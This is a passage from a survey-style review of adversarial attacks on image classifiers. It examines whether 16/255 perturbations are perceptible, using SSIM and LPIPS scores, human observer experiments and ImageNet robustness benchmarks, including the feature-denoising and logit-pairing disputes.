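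$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

where μ is the mean of a patch, σ its standard deviation and σ<sub>xy</sub> the covariance of the two patches. The small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for values from 0 to 1, prevent division by zero. Software normally averages the result over many small patches. Identical pictures score 1.

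The formula partly reproduces masking. If each value in a completely flat patch moves 16 steps up or down, in a fine pattern that leaves the mean unchanged, the patch scores about 0.19. With the same perturbation, a patch that already varied with a standard deviation of 51 steps, unrelated to the perturbation, would score about 0.95. When the perturbation is 4 steps, the flat patch scores 0.79 and the varied patch scores above 0.99.

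But SSIM can stay high even when a change is easy to see. Suppose an attack darkens a large patch of a white background evenly by 16 steps. Inside the patch, SSIM is 0.998 because only the mean has changed. Only the small windows that straddle the patch's edge score badly, about 0.5 at worst. A viewer would plainly see the 14 per cent darkening, but the picture's average SSIM would hardly change. Because SSIM penalizes speckle so much more than smooth shapes, it is poorly suited to the kind of change that Qin and colleagues described.

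Learned perceptual image patch similarity, LPIPS, uses a trained image network instead of a fixed formula. The software feeds both pictures to the network and compares its internal responses, layer by layer and position by position:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot \big(\hat{f}^{\,l}_{hw}(x) - \hat{f}^{\,l}_{hw}(x')\big)\big\|_2^2$$

Here *f̂* is the normalised response at layer *l* and position (*h*, *w*), and *H* and *W* are the layer's height and width. The weights *w* come from fitting the score to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. Identical pictures score 0, and a higher score means a larger difference. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which uses LPIPS to limit attackers, found a correlation of 0.94 between this score and how often people noticed an attack.

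### Measured scores

Eddoubi and colleagues scored all the attacked pictures in RAID, their dataset for testing detectors of generated images. The pictures are 256 by 256 crops of real and generated images, not ImageNet photographs. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about pictures. They compared the perturbations with two harmless operations: saving a picture as a high-quality JPEG, and cropping it by two pixels before resizing.

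| Source | Change | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Attack at 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Attack at 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | Attack at 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | JPEG copy | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |

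In RAID, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increases mean LPIPS by a factor of more than 2.5. Scores at 16/255 also vary widely between images, with a standard deviation of 0.13. An image one standard deviation below the mean scores 0.11, not far above the average at 8/255. Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call any of these perturbations imperceptible, and say that budgets of 16/255 and 32/255 introduce "clearly measurable structural changes".

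Khanmohammadi and colleagues call an 8/255 change small but "not strictly imperceptible", and report that it is visible on close inspection in a minority of the pictures. Some pictures changed much more than average, and the highest LPIPS for a single picture was 0.385, nearly six times the mean.

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports LPIPS scores for seven attacks on an ordinary model at 16/255, using 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs from the set made for the 2017 contest. Projected gradient descent averaged 0.155. The other six attacks, all designed to fool unseen models, scored between 0.214 and 0.343. The range includes the RAID average for the same budget, which suggests that the RAID figure is not specific to generated images.

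*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks* also shows that an attacker can lower the LPIPS score without lowering the budget. Many attacks push a large share of the values to the limit, which produces coloured speckle and ringing around edges. Dai and colleagues added a penalty that appears to pull some of those values back. With one common attack, LPIPS fell from 0.289 to 0.198 and the average success rate rose from 42.9 to 44.2 per cent, while the largest change stayed at 16 steps.

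*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 attacks and found that nearly all scored worse than projected gradient descent on five measures of visibility. It concluded that comparing attacks under one shared L-infinity limit is unfair. Dai and colleagues agree about the limit but dispute the ranking. Projected gradient descent succeeded only 32 per cent of the time at 16/255, and the stronger attacks reach that rate at smaller budgets, with better visibility scores. On this view, 16/255 is one of many possible trade-offs between success and visibility, and attackers who want to stay unnoticed would often choose a smaller budget.

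Scores at other budgets confirm that the budget and the score are only loosely linked. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) reports SSIMs of 0.863, 0.788 and 0.603 for a conventional attack at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, so its images at 4/255 have about the same SSIM as the RAID images at 8/255. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues allowed 20/255 and measured an SSIM of 0.94 and an LPIPS of 0.039, both better than for either set at 8/255 in the table. Their attack tries to hide one object from the model and stops once it succeeds.

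### Why no score settles visibility or the label

Neither SSIM nor LPIPS has a value at which a change becomes visible. Few people would notice the two-pixel crop, but its SSIM is 0.696 because it shifts fine detail out of line. That is far worse than the attack at 8/255 and only a little better than the RAID pictures at 16/255. LPIPS gives the crop a more sensible score, but a strong correlation with human detection across many pictures isn't enough to predict whether a viewer will notice the change in a particular picture, where a single blotch in the sky may make it visible.

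The scores are even less reliable for comparing different kinds of attack. In *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, Bezirganyan (2023) concluded that LPIPS could not put attacks with ordinary norm limits on the same scale as attacks limited by how far they move brightness across the picture. LPIPS also relies on a neural network, so it is itself vulnerable to adversarial changes. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) took cases where the scores and people agreed on which of two pictures was closer to a reference, then reversed the scores' ranking with small adversarial changes. Attacks prepared against LPIPS also worked against other measures, including SSIM.

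Both measures also need the original picture, which a viewer usually doesn't have. *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* points out that people in everyday conditions rarely compare the same image with and without the thing they are looking for. Someone who sees only the attacked photograph may mistake a faint pattern for film grain or a shadow, and so miss a change that is perceptible under the side-by-side definition used in this debate.

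The scores don't measure whether an image keeps its true label. Speckle over a bobsled and a faint washer drawn beside the bobsled could receive the same LPIPS score, but only the washer would give a viewer reason to doubt the label. The measurements above also come from attacks on ordinary classifiers, detectors of generated images and vision-language models, and none covers the adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers whose attacked images started the dispute.

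## Experiments with human observers

An observer shown a perturbed image may notice that it has been altered, may still see the original object but lean slightly towards another class when forced to choose, or may report a different class altogether. Only the third response suggests that the original label no longer applies.

### Do people notice the change?

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people online 50 bird pictures each and asked whether each picture was perturbed. The pictures were ten photographs, each shown in its original form and with attacks at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Participants almost always missed the changes at 1/255, but they spotted most of the attacked pictures at 4/255 and more than 80 per cent at 8/255.

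A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered pictures that people call perturbed, because someone who answered "perturbed" every time would detect every attack. Pictures changed by 1/255 look almost exactly like the originals, so participants who gave that answer too readily would have given it for many of them. They rarely did, so most of the detections at 8/255 are probably real.

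The conditions favoured detection. Before the test, participants saw an unaltered picture next to one attacked at 8/255, so they knew what to look for. Each photograph also appeared five times, which let them compare versions from memory. Someone who saw one attacked picture without warning would probably notice less. Redgrave and Czajka did not test 16/255, but doubling the budget of the same attack should not make it harder to see. They think even attacks at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful. In describing the survey, they name the two network designs they attacked but don't say whether the networks were adversarially trained, which would affect how the perturbations look.

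*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a more recent experiment that did use a budget of 16, with attacks on models that answer questions about pictures. Participants sorted 25 attacked and 25 unaltered pictures into "perturbed" and "clean". They caught 42 per cent of the attacked pictures at 16 and 27.4 per cent at 8. Both figures are far below the 80 per cent that Redgrave and Czajka found at 8/255.

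The paper presents the 42 per cent as evidence of stealth, because 58 per cent of the perturbed pictures passed as clean even though participants were looking for perturbations. The attack's stealth again depends on the false alarms. If participants also called 10 per cent of the unaltered pictures perturbed, they could distinguish perturbed from unaltered pictures well above chance, and the change would not be imperceptible as this debate defines the word. If they called 42 per cent of the unaltered pictures perturbed, they were only guessing. Their accuracy on the unaltered pictures was lower in the test at 8, so they may have guessed more when the perturbations were fainter.

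The same paper compared four attacks, all at a budget of 16. Ten participants each looked at 40 pictures and picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. The experimenters told them that exactly half were perturbed, although all of them were. Participants picked 84 per cent of the pictures from the most visible attack, 54 per cent from the next, and about 30 per cent from each of the other two. Since everyone had to pick half, these rates only rank the attacks and don't show how many changes people would notice unprompted. But like the image-distance scores, the ranking suggests that attacks with the same L-infinity budget can differ greatly in visibility.

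Showing people an attacked picture beside its original is a stricter test. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (Göpfert, Artelt et al., 2020) reports such a test with 80 ImageNet photographs and 35 participants. Participants saw two pictures side by side for five seconds and said whether they were identical or different. They almost always answered "identical" when the pictures were the same. When one had been altered with the standard iterative attack of Kurakin and colleagues, they answered "identical" less than half the time on average.

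Göpfert and colleagues also tried an attack that changes only regions with a lot of local detail, where masking should hide the changes. Participants answered "identical" more than half the time, and the researchers conclude that people do not perceive these pictures as different from the originals. That conclusion is too strong, because their own statistical test shows that people called these pairs identical less often than they did truly identical pairs. Neither attack had a fixed budget comparable to 16/255. Each took small steps until an ordinary model assigned the image to the target class with 99 per cent confidence. The experiment therefore shows that the placement of a change affects whether people see it, but it does not measure how visible 16/255 perturbations are.

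People do no better than guessing when asked to detect very small perturbations. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, showed 50 people two pictures in quick succession, each for a tenth of a second, and asked whether they were completely identical. For perturbations with an L2 norm of 1, participants were right 51 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They were paying attention, since they got 97.4 per cent right when the two pictures were obviously different. However, an L2 norm of 1, spread evenly over a cropped ImageNet picture, changes each value by less than one step out of 255, so the result has little bearing on 16/255.

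Guo and colleagues designed these perturbations to change the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, and the neurons responded at a norm of 1. At a norm of 10, altering a picture that normally drew a weak response could make a neuron fire more strongly than it did for pictures from its preferred class. The altered pictures usually didn't look like members of that class, so a strong response in single neurons isn't evidence that the picture shows something else.

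Vision researchers call the smallest change that people can detect a just-noticeable difference. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment in which the L-infinity norm of these differences varied between pictures, so it did not reliably measure visibility. Neither did SSIM or norms computed on a network's internal responses. The L3 norm, the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute changes, was the best match, but it also varied considerably. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* also used just-noticeable differences, with L-infinity attacks among others, to test whether LPIPS would make a better limit. A single L-infinity budget is unlikely to match the threshold of visibility for all pictures, but evidence from prepared viewers indicates that the threshold is below 8/255 for at least some common attacks.

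### Does the change sway a forced choice?

People with unlimited time name a familiar object correctly in nearly every photograph, so a perturbation that influenced them only weakly would not show in their answers. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore made the task hard in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Their 38 participants saw an ImageNet picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of high-contrast noise that cut short their processing of the picture. They then chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

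Elsayed and colleagues made the perturbations by attacking ten ordinary models at once, after adding a first layer to each that blurs the picture away from the centre of gaze, much as the eye does. They allowed perturbations of up to 32/255, twice the limit in dispute. Perturbations this large might cause errors just by making the picture worse, so they also tested each perturbation upside down. The flipped version has the same norm and texture but no longer lines up with the picture, and it changed the predictions of two models not used in the attack in fewer than 1.5 per cent of cases.

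Participants made more mistakes with the real perturbation than with the flipped one. In a later analysis of the same experiment, the estimated difference was between 4 and 9 percentage points. Many participants were tested on more than one pair of classes, and accuracy was lower with the real perturbation in only 61 of the 91 combinations of participant and pair.

Another condition tested whether the perturbation pushes people towards a particular class. Participants had to choose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog", for an image that belonged to neither, such as an aeroplane. The image was perturbed at 40/255 to make the models classify it as one of the two. For all three pairs of classes, participants chose the targeted class more than half the time. Poor image quality can't explain this, because it wouldn't favour one wrong answer over the other.

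Elsayed and colleagues call their perturbations "perceptible but class-preserving". They chose a budget large enough to be noticeable on a screen but too small to change which class a person with no time limit would assign. They also compressed each picture's colour values into the range from 40 to 215 to leave room for the perturbation. This removed almost a third of the available contrast, so a change of 32 steps was larger relative to the picture's contrast than it would normally be.

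*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used smaller budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16/255 on photographs from two other collections. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, now with no time limit, and were asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. Because both versions showed the same object, participants couldn't choose between them based on the object itself.

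They ran three versions of the experiment, each with almost 400 people:

- In one, the photograph already showed a cat. One attack made it more cat-like to the models and the other made it less so. People could have answered correctly just by choosing the sharper picture.
- In another, the photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right.
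- In the last, the two perturbations aimed at different classes, such as sheep and chair. Some trials asked which picture looked more like a sheep and others which looked more like a chair. A general preference for the cleaner picture cannot produce the right answer to both questions.

In all three versions, people were slightly more likely than chance to choose the picture that the models favoured. Averaged over the budgets, the rate was about 54 per cent in the first version and 56 per cent in the other two. People would reach 56 per cent if the perturbation decided their answer in 12 per cent of trials and they guessed at random in the rest. The effect grew with the budget but was already reliable at 2/255. In the sheep-or-chair version, people followed the attack 52 per cent of the time at 2/255, while a neural network that was not used to make the attack followed it 85.3 per cent of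 the time.

The result at 2/255 makes the strict definition of "imperceptible" hard to apply. If people's answers depend on which perturbation is in which picture, they can tell the two pictures apart better than chance, although by so little that it takes hundreds of participants to detect. Both pictures were altered and may differ from each other by up to twice the budget, so this was not quite a comparison with an original. Still, a large enough experiment may find some effect at almost any budget. For judging 16/255, it is more useful to ask how often people notice a change than whether they ever do.

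Veerabadran and colleagues also compared attacks on two types of ordinary model at 16/255. Convolutional networks scan a picture with small filters, while self-attention networks can relate distant parts of it directly. When people were asked which of two attacked pictures looked more like the target class, they chose the one made with self-attention networks about 60 per cent of the time. Perturbations from those networks contained more edges, and people tended to choose the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges. This fits the explanation for the shapes in the bobsled picture.

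A forced choice can easily exaggerate such agreement, as a related dispute shows. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a machine had given to a strange picture. The pictures included abstract patterns that a network confidently labeled as a bagel or a pinwheel, handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-drawn objects with misleading textures. Most were not slightly altered photographs. In eight experiments, most participants agreed with the machine more often than chance, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a good guide to a machine's mistakes.

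In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and objected to how agreement was measured. In the experiment with 48 possible labels and 48 pictures, a participant counted as agreeing with the machine if they matched it on as few as two pictures. Half of those who matched it on one picture also counted. By this measure, 45 per cent of participants choosing labels at random would agree with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of pictures on which people chose the machine's label.

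| Pictures and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, 2 labels | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Altered digits, 9 labels | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noise patch, 2 labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Computer-drawn objects, 2 labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The first percentage column shows that agreement is widespread, and the second shows that it is often weak. Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments to find out where the remaining agreement came from. In one, people chose among four labels for an abstract pattern. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the machine 49.8 per cent of the time. When the wrong labels shared an obvious feature with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. For example, a glowing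 orange curve that the machine labelled a volcano could just as well be a lighter or a table lamp. In another experiment, with pictures that resembled television static, agreement was no better than chance.

The reanalysis makes a strong case that people were often eliminating poor options instead of recognizing the machine's answer in the image. Some agreement between people and the machine remains, and whether the same holds for small perturbations of photographs is still open. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that people could guess the machine's answer when an attack makes tiny changes all over a photograph.

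Zhou and Firestone also distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A forced choice can't separate the two, because participants have to pick a label either way. When Veerabadran and colleagues' participants said that one of two pictures looked more like a cat, they were reporting a faint resemblance at most. An attacked image of a bobsled could likewise look a little like a washer and still be an image of a bobsled.

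### Does the change alter the reported class?

Attacks on ordinary models rarely change the class that people report, even at 16/255. Participants in a study by Veerabadran and colleagues made relatively few errors when classifying single attacked pictures at that budget. At 32/255, another 50 participants had unlimited time to decide whether a picture showed a cat or a dog. They were wrong 13.5 per cent of the time with the real perturbation and 8.9 per cent with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of this difference may arise because the perturbation covers up useful parts of the picture. Qin and colleagues attacked a robust model instead, and their results are very different.

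Gaziv and colleagues tested attacks on ordinary and robust models in the same experiment. They used ImageNet photographs from nine broad animal classes, such as dog, bird and fish. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no noise afterwards, and the 119 online participants then chose one of the nine classes. The perturbations came from four networks of the same design, one trained ordinarily and three trained adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

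With an untargeted attack of L2 norm 30 on the network trained at 3, about 90 per cent of people's reports no longer named the original class. Attacks of the same size on the ordinary network hardly changed the reports. Targeted attacks had nearly as strong an effect, with people reporting the target class about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for random answers. As a control, Gaziv and colleagues moved the original picture towards a real photograph of the target class, within the same budget. This had no visible effect on the reports, so adding a trace of another photograph isn't enough to mislead people at this size.

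The difference between the two kinds of network is the best experimental support for Qin and colleagues' reading of the bobsled picture. It shows that an attack on a robust model can add or remove what people use to recognise an object.

But the experiment does not show that 16/255 is too large for ImageNet, partly because an L2 norm of 30 is larger than a 16/255 perturbation can have. Spread evenly over a picture, a norm of 30 changes each value by almost 20 steps of 1/255. The norm at 16/255 is at most 24.3, and Chen and colleagues measured only about 10.7 for projected gradient descent.

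The type of limit also matters because an L2 attack can concentrate its changes on an animal's head. Gaziv and colleagues made some pictures with an L-infinity limit and thought the effect looked similar, but they judged this by eye rather than by counting participants' answers. They also found that targeted attacks had a significantly weaker effect when the network had trained against L-infinity attacks instead of L2 attacks. Most of the ImageNet defences in this dispute trained against L-infinity attacks.

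The effect of the nine classes is harder to judge. Participants couldn't answer "a dog with strange markings" or "I can't tell", so some of the lost reports may come from people who were merely unsure. But the nine classes are very different from one another, and a smaller change might be enough to turn one of ImageNet's dog breeds into another.

Gaziv and colleagues repeated the experiment with displays from 100 to 800 milliseconds and found little difference, which weakens the objection that the display was too short. But even 800 milliseconds is too short for a careful look, and people who label pictures for a dataset can take as long as they like. None of the experiments described here tested Qin and colleagues' suspicion directly by asking people to classify, without a time limit, ImageNet pictures from L-infinity attacks at 16/255 on a robust classifier.

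Gaziv and colleagues also estimated that, with perturbations from the most effective network, people began to report the target class more than 10 per cent of the time at an L2 norm of about 9. An attack at 16/255 can easily exceed that norm, so people's reports could plausibly change somewhat at this budget. The researchers found that people needed a perturbation about twice as large as a robust network did for their reports to change as much. Between those two sizes, the network's answer changes but most people's answers do not. The network's errors in that range are real, and a test with a suitably small budget can still find them.

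Perturbations from robust models can also make the correct class easier to recognise. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) changed pictures of animals to raise a robust network's score for the true class, the reverse of the usual attack. People then chose the correct class out of 16 more often, and the improvement grew with the size of the change. Ordinary enhancements, such as contrast adjustment, did not help, although they changed the pictures more. The examples shown have L2 norms of up to 20, which is within the range of L2 norms that a 16/255 limit allows. Changes of this size can therefore carry information about a class that people use. However, strengthening the existing impression of an animal is probably easier than replacing it with another, so the result doesn't show how often an attack would change the class people report.

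Attacks within an L-infinity limit of only 8/255 have also changed the class people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on a multi-resolution model like the one in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. After one attack, both the model and human observers overwhelmingly classified a picture of a house as a road. After another, people consistently saw a mountain in a picture of the sea. The paper says that successful attacks on this model affected human perception "not infrequently" and questions whether benchmarks should count such cases as the model's failures.

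These examples are striking, but they don't establish how often such changes occur. House, road, sea and mountain are also classes from CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, and not from ImageNet. In an image that small, a house may be a few blurred patches, and people may be unsure what it is even before an attack. A full-size photograph usually shows the windows, door and roof in enough detail that faint shapes on top would not make anyone doubt it was a house. Larger images are not necessarily safer, though, because an attacker on ImageNet has 49 times as many values to change. The fact that a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes the class of tiny images therefore doesn't establish whether it would do so on ImageNet.

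## Benchmark results at different budgets

Qin and colleagues objected to 16/255 just after reporting that every defence they tested scored below 8 per cent at that budget. They tested a 152-layer network, ResNet-152, trained in three ways: their own method, local linearization; standard adversarial training; and the feature denoising of Xie and colleagues, which adds noise-suppressing layers. They trained all three networks themselves for 4/255, but for 16/255 they trained only their own and used published networks for the other two.

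| Budget | Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under untargeted attack | Success of random-target attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255 | Feature denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| 4/255 | Local linearization | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial training | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | Feature denoising | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
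| 16/255 | Local linearization | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

Each attack ran for 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points and counted as successful if any of the 20 runs succeeded. Because this takes a lot of compute, Qin and colleagues used only the first 1,000 test images. At that sample size, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for a score near 47 per cent and 0.8 points for a score near 7 per cent. The lead of local linearization at 4/255 is therefore probably real, but the differences between the three methods at 16/255 are too small to rank them reliably.

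The true scores may be even lower. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues ran an attack that targeted every wrong class in turn, which cut the accuracy of one adversarially trained network from 55.3 to 49.8 per cent. They didn't run this attack on ImageNet because looping over 1,000 classes could take days on 50 GPUs.

The attacker draws the target at random from the 999 wrong classes, so the success rate in the last column of the table also gives a rough estimate of the average share of those classes that the attack can produce for a picture. At 4/255, the rate of 0.4 per cent corresponds to about four classes, although this rests on only four successes in 1,000 attempts. At 16/255, the rates correspond to between 380 and 440 classes.

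### One network, three scores

Xie and colleagues had reported much higher accuracy for feature denoising at 16/255 than the 7.5 per cent that Qin and colleagues measured. In Xie's tests, the network kept 55.7 per cent accuracy under a 10-step attack, 45.5 per cent under 100 steps and 42.6 per cent under 2,000 steps. Accuracy fell little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

Most of the difference probably comes from the attacker's goal. Xie and colleagues gave the attacker one random target class per image, then checked whether the network still predicted the true class. If the attacker tries to get a bobsled classified as a washer and the network predicts "snowmobile", the attack has missed its target, but the prediction still counts as wrong. An untargeted attacker would have aimed for "snowmobile" if that was the easiest error to cause.

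| What counts as a success for the defence at 16/255 | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The network does not give the attacker's random target class | 62% | Qin and colleagues |
| The network gives the true class, although the attacker aimed at a random target | 42.6% | Xie and colleagues |
| The network gives the true class, although the attacker aimed at any error | 7.5% | Qin and colleagues |

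The test images and the attacks also differed. Xie and colleagues used all 50,000 validation images and did not give the attacker 20 starting points. These differences are unlikely to account for a 35-point gap.

Training also widened the gap, because Xie and colleagues used only targeted attacks in adversarial training. The network was never trained on the untargeted attacks that later defeated it. The networks in the 16/255 rows for adversarial training and feature denoising were both trained this way, so their scores don't show what training against untargeted attacks would have achieved.

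Changing what the attacker knows can affect accuracy as much as changing the attacker's goal. In the 2018 contest, which had a limit of 32/255, the winning entry was based on feature denoising and faced 48 attackers who could not inspect it. It classified 50.6 per cent of the pictures correctly under all 48 attacks. A defence of this type could therefore classify half of the pictures correctly at 32/255 in one test and almost none at 16/255 in another.

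### The dispute over logit pairing

An attack that stops too early can also make a defence look strong, which was the issue in the dispute over adversarial logit pairing. Kannan and colleagues reported that the method kept 27.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attacks of up to 16/255, compared with 3.9 per cent for their version of standard adversarial training. All the attacks were targeted, and none ran for more than ten steps.

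When Engstrom and colleagues re-tested the released network, 100 attack steps reduced its accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, targeted attacks at 16/255 reduced its accuracy to 0.6 per cent and produced the attacker's chosen class 98.6 per cent of the time. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1 per cent.

They also plotted the loss around individual test images. Logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lowered the loss near the original image, which slowed the attack but didn't stop it. At 16/255, the attack reduced the accuracy of both the defended network and an ordinary one to roughly zero. The title of another paper from later in 2018, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, gives the same diagnosis.

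In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from different networks, which they had not released and were still investigating. Strictly speaking, Engstrom and colleagues' result therefore applies to the released network and does not refute the 27.9 per cent figure. But nobody outside the team could check that figure, and the released network was the only public evidence for the method on ImageNet.

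Logit pairing failed the targeted test that its own developers had chosen, once someone ran it for long enough. Feature denoising, by contrast, lost only 13 points when Xie and colleagues ran 200 times as many steps, but it collapsed when Qin and colleagues changed the attack's goal. Its targeted robustness seems to have been real, but that is a weaker property than many readers would take "robust at 16/255" to mean.

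### Should confusing two dog breeds count?

Kannan and colleagues used only targeted attacks because, like Kurakin and colleagues before them, they thought that a confusion between two breeds of dog may not be meaningful. They relied on Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), who broke a series of published defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and scored their ImageNet attacks by whether the model predicted a randomly chosen class.

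That argument concerns how to judge an attack. Someone who claims to have broken a defence should show more than that the model confuses one breed with another, and forcing a particular class is strictly harder than causing any error. But Athalye and colleagues added that for a defender "the harder task is to argue robustness to untargeted attacks". Engstrom and colleagues made the same objection to logit pairing, arguing that advice meant for attackers doesn't apply to defenders.

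People from both sides of the logit-pairing dispute then wrote a guide together, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). They recommend using both kinds of attack and stating which is which. They also point out that the errors that matter depend on the purpose of the test. Someone defending against malware, for instance, may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

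Some errors are more serious than others, as the case for targeted scoring holds, but a random target is a poor way to select the serious ones. An attacker who wants a harmful error would choose the easiest harmful class, and could settle for another if that failed. Random-target scoring doesn't allow for this choice, so it leaves out many serious errors along with the trivial confusions.

The dog-breed argument is also much weaker at 16/255 than at 4/255. If an attack at 4/255 can reach only about four wrong classes for the average image, most of them may well be close relatives of the true class. But if an attack at 16/255 can reach about 400, many of them would not be dogs even when the photograph shows a dog, because ImageNet has only roughly 120 dog breeds. An untargeted score of 7 per cent may still include many small errors, because the attacker takes whichever error is easiest, but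 the same networks can evidently be made to commit large ones too.

### Scores at 4/255 since 2019

Most comparisons of defences now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Some follow the gradient and others don't need it, which helps against defences that only make the gradient misleading. A picture counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. *RobustBench* uses AutoAttack because, in a large re-evaluation, almost every defence had lower accuracy under it than originally reported. It accepts only defences that have usable gradients, give the same answer every time, and don't run an optimization procedure when classifying a picture. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and lists the lowest known robust accuracy for each defence.

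For L-infinity attacks on ImageNet, the benchmark uses a budget of 4/255. These are some of the entries in the list that accompanies its software, where the most recent papers are from 2024:

| Network and source of the method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.5% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, 2019 | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| WideResNet-50-2, 2020 | 68.5% | 38.1% |
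| XCiT-L12, 2022 | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L with a modified first stage, 2023 | 77.0% | 57.7% |
| Swin-L, 2023 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| Swin-L with the MIMIR method, 2023 | 78.6% | 59.7% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 scores zero at 4/255, so this is not an easy budget. The best robust networks in the list score roughly double the 2019 result, and they also classify unaltered images better than the ordinary ResNet-50. But they are much larger, so an ordinary network of the same size would be a fairer comparison.

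A newer paper, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), gives slightly higher figures. It lists four robust networks evaluated by ARES, another collection of robust models and tests. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, Swin-L keeps 62.3 per cent accuracy, ConvNeXt-L 60.1, ViT-B/16 49.7 and ResNet-101 42.2. Reznik and colleagues checked these figures themselves.

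Their Swin-L appears to be the network listed at 59.6 per cent on *RobustBench*. The ARES score comes from a random sample of 1,000 pictures and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 2.7-point difference could easily be chance. The sample also seems a little easier, since clean accuracy is higher on it too. The two figures are better read as one result of about 60 per cent than as progress between 2023 and 2026.

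Much of the improvement since 2019 came with newer and larger designs. Singh, Croce and Hein, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, observed that researchers had mostly studied adversarial training on small datasets and older ResNets, and looked for a training scheme that would work across modern designs. In the RobustBench list, their ConvNeXt networks score 49.5, 52.4, 56.1 and 57.7 per cent, from smallest to largest. The last increase in size adds only 1.6 points.

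CIFAR-10 looks easier than ImageNet, since the top model in its L-infinity ranking keeps 73.7 per cent accuracy at 8/255, twice the ImageNet budget. But that model chooses among only ten classes, which are usually far apart, and each pixel in the small images covers much more of the object.

None of these ImageNet scores measures how the same networks would do at 8/255 or 16/255. The white-box results at 16/255 described above are all from 2018 and 2019, when the best networks were far less robust at 4/255 than today's, so they are a poor basis for judging what is achievable at 16/255.

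### Why the scores fall at 16/255

A large enough budget reduces any classifier to guessing, because at 128/255 an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey. Athalye and colleagues treat an attack that fails even without a limit as faulty, and Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to plot the success rate at increasing budgets until it reaches 100 per cent. A low score at a large budget is therefore not a fault in itself, but the near-zero accuracy of the 2019 networks at 16/255 needs explaining, because a person can still recognise the objects in most pictures with that much noise.

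The networks may have been too weak, adversarial training may have broken down at large budgets, or the attacks may have changed what the pictures show, making many of the "errors" correct answers. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the available results support each to a different degree.

#### Weak networks

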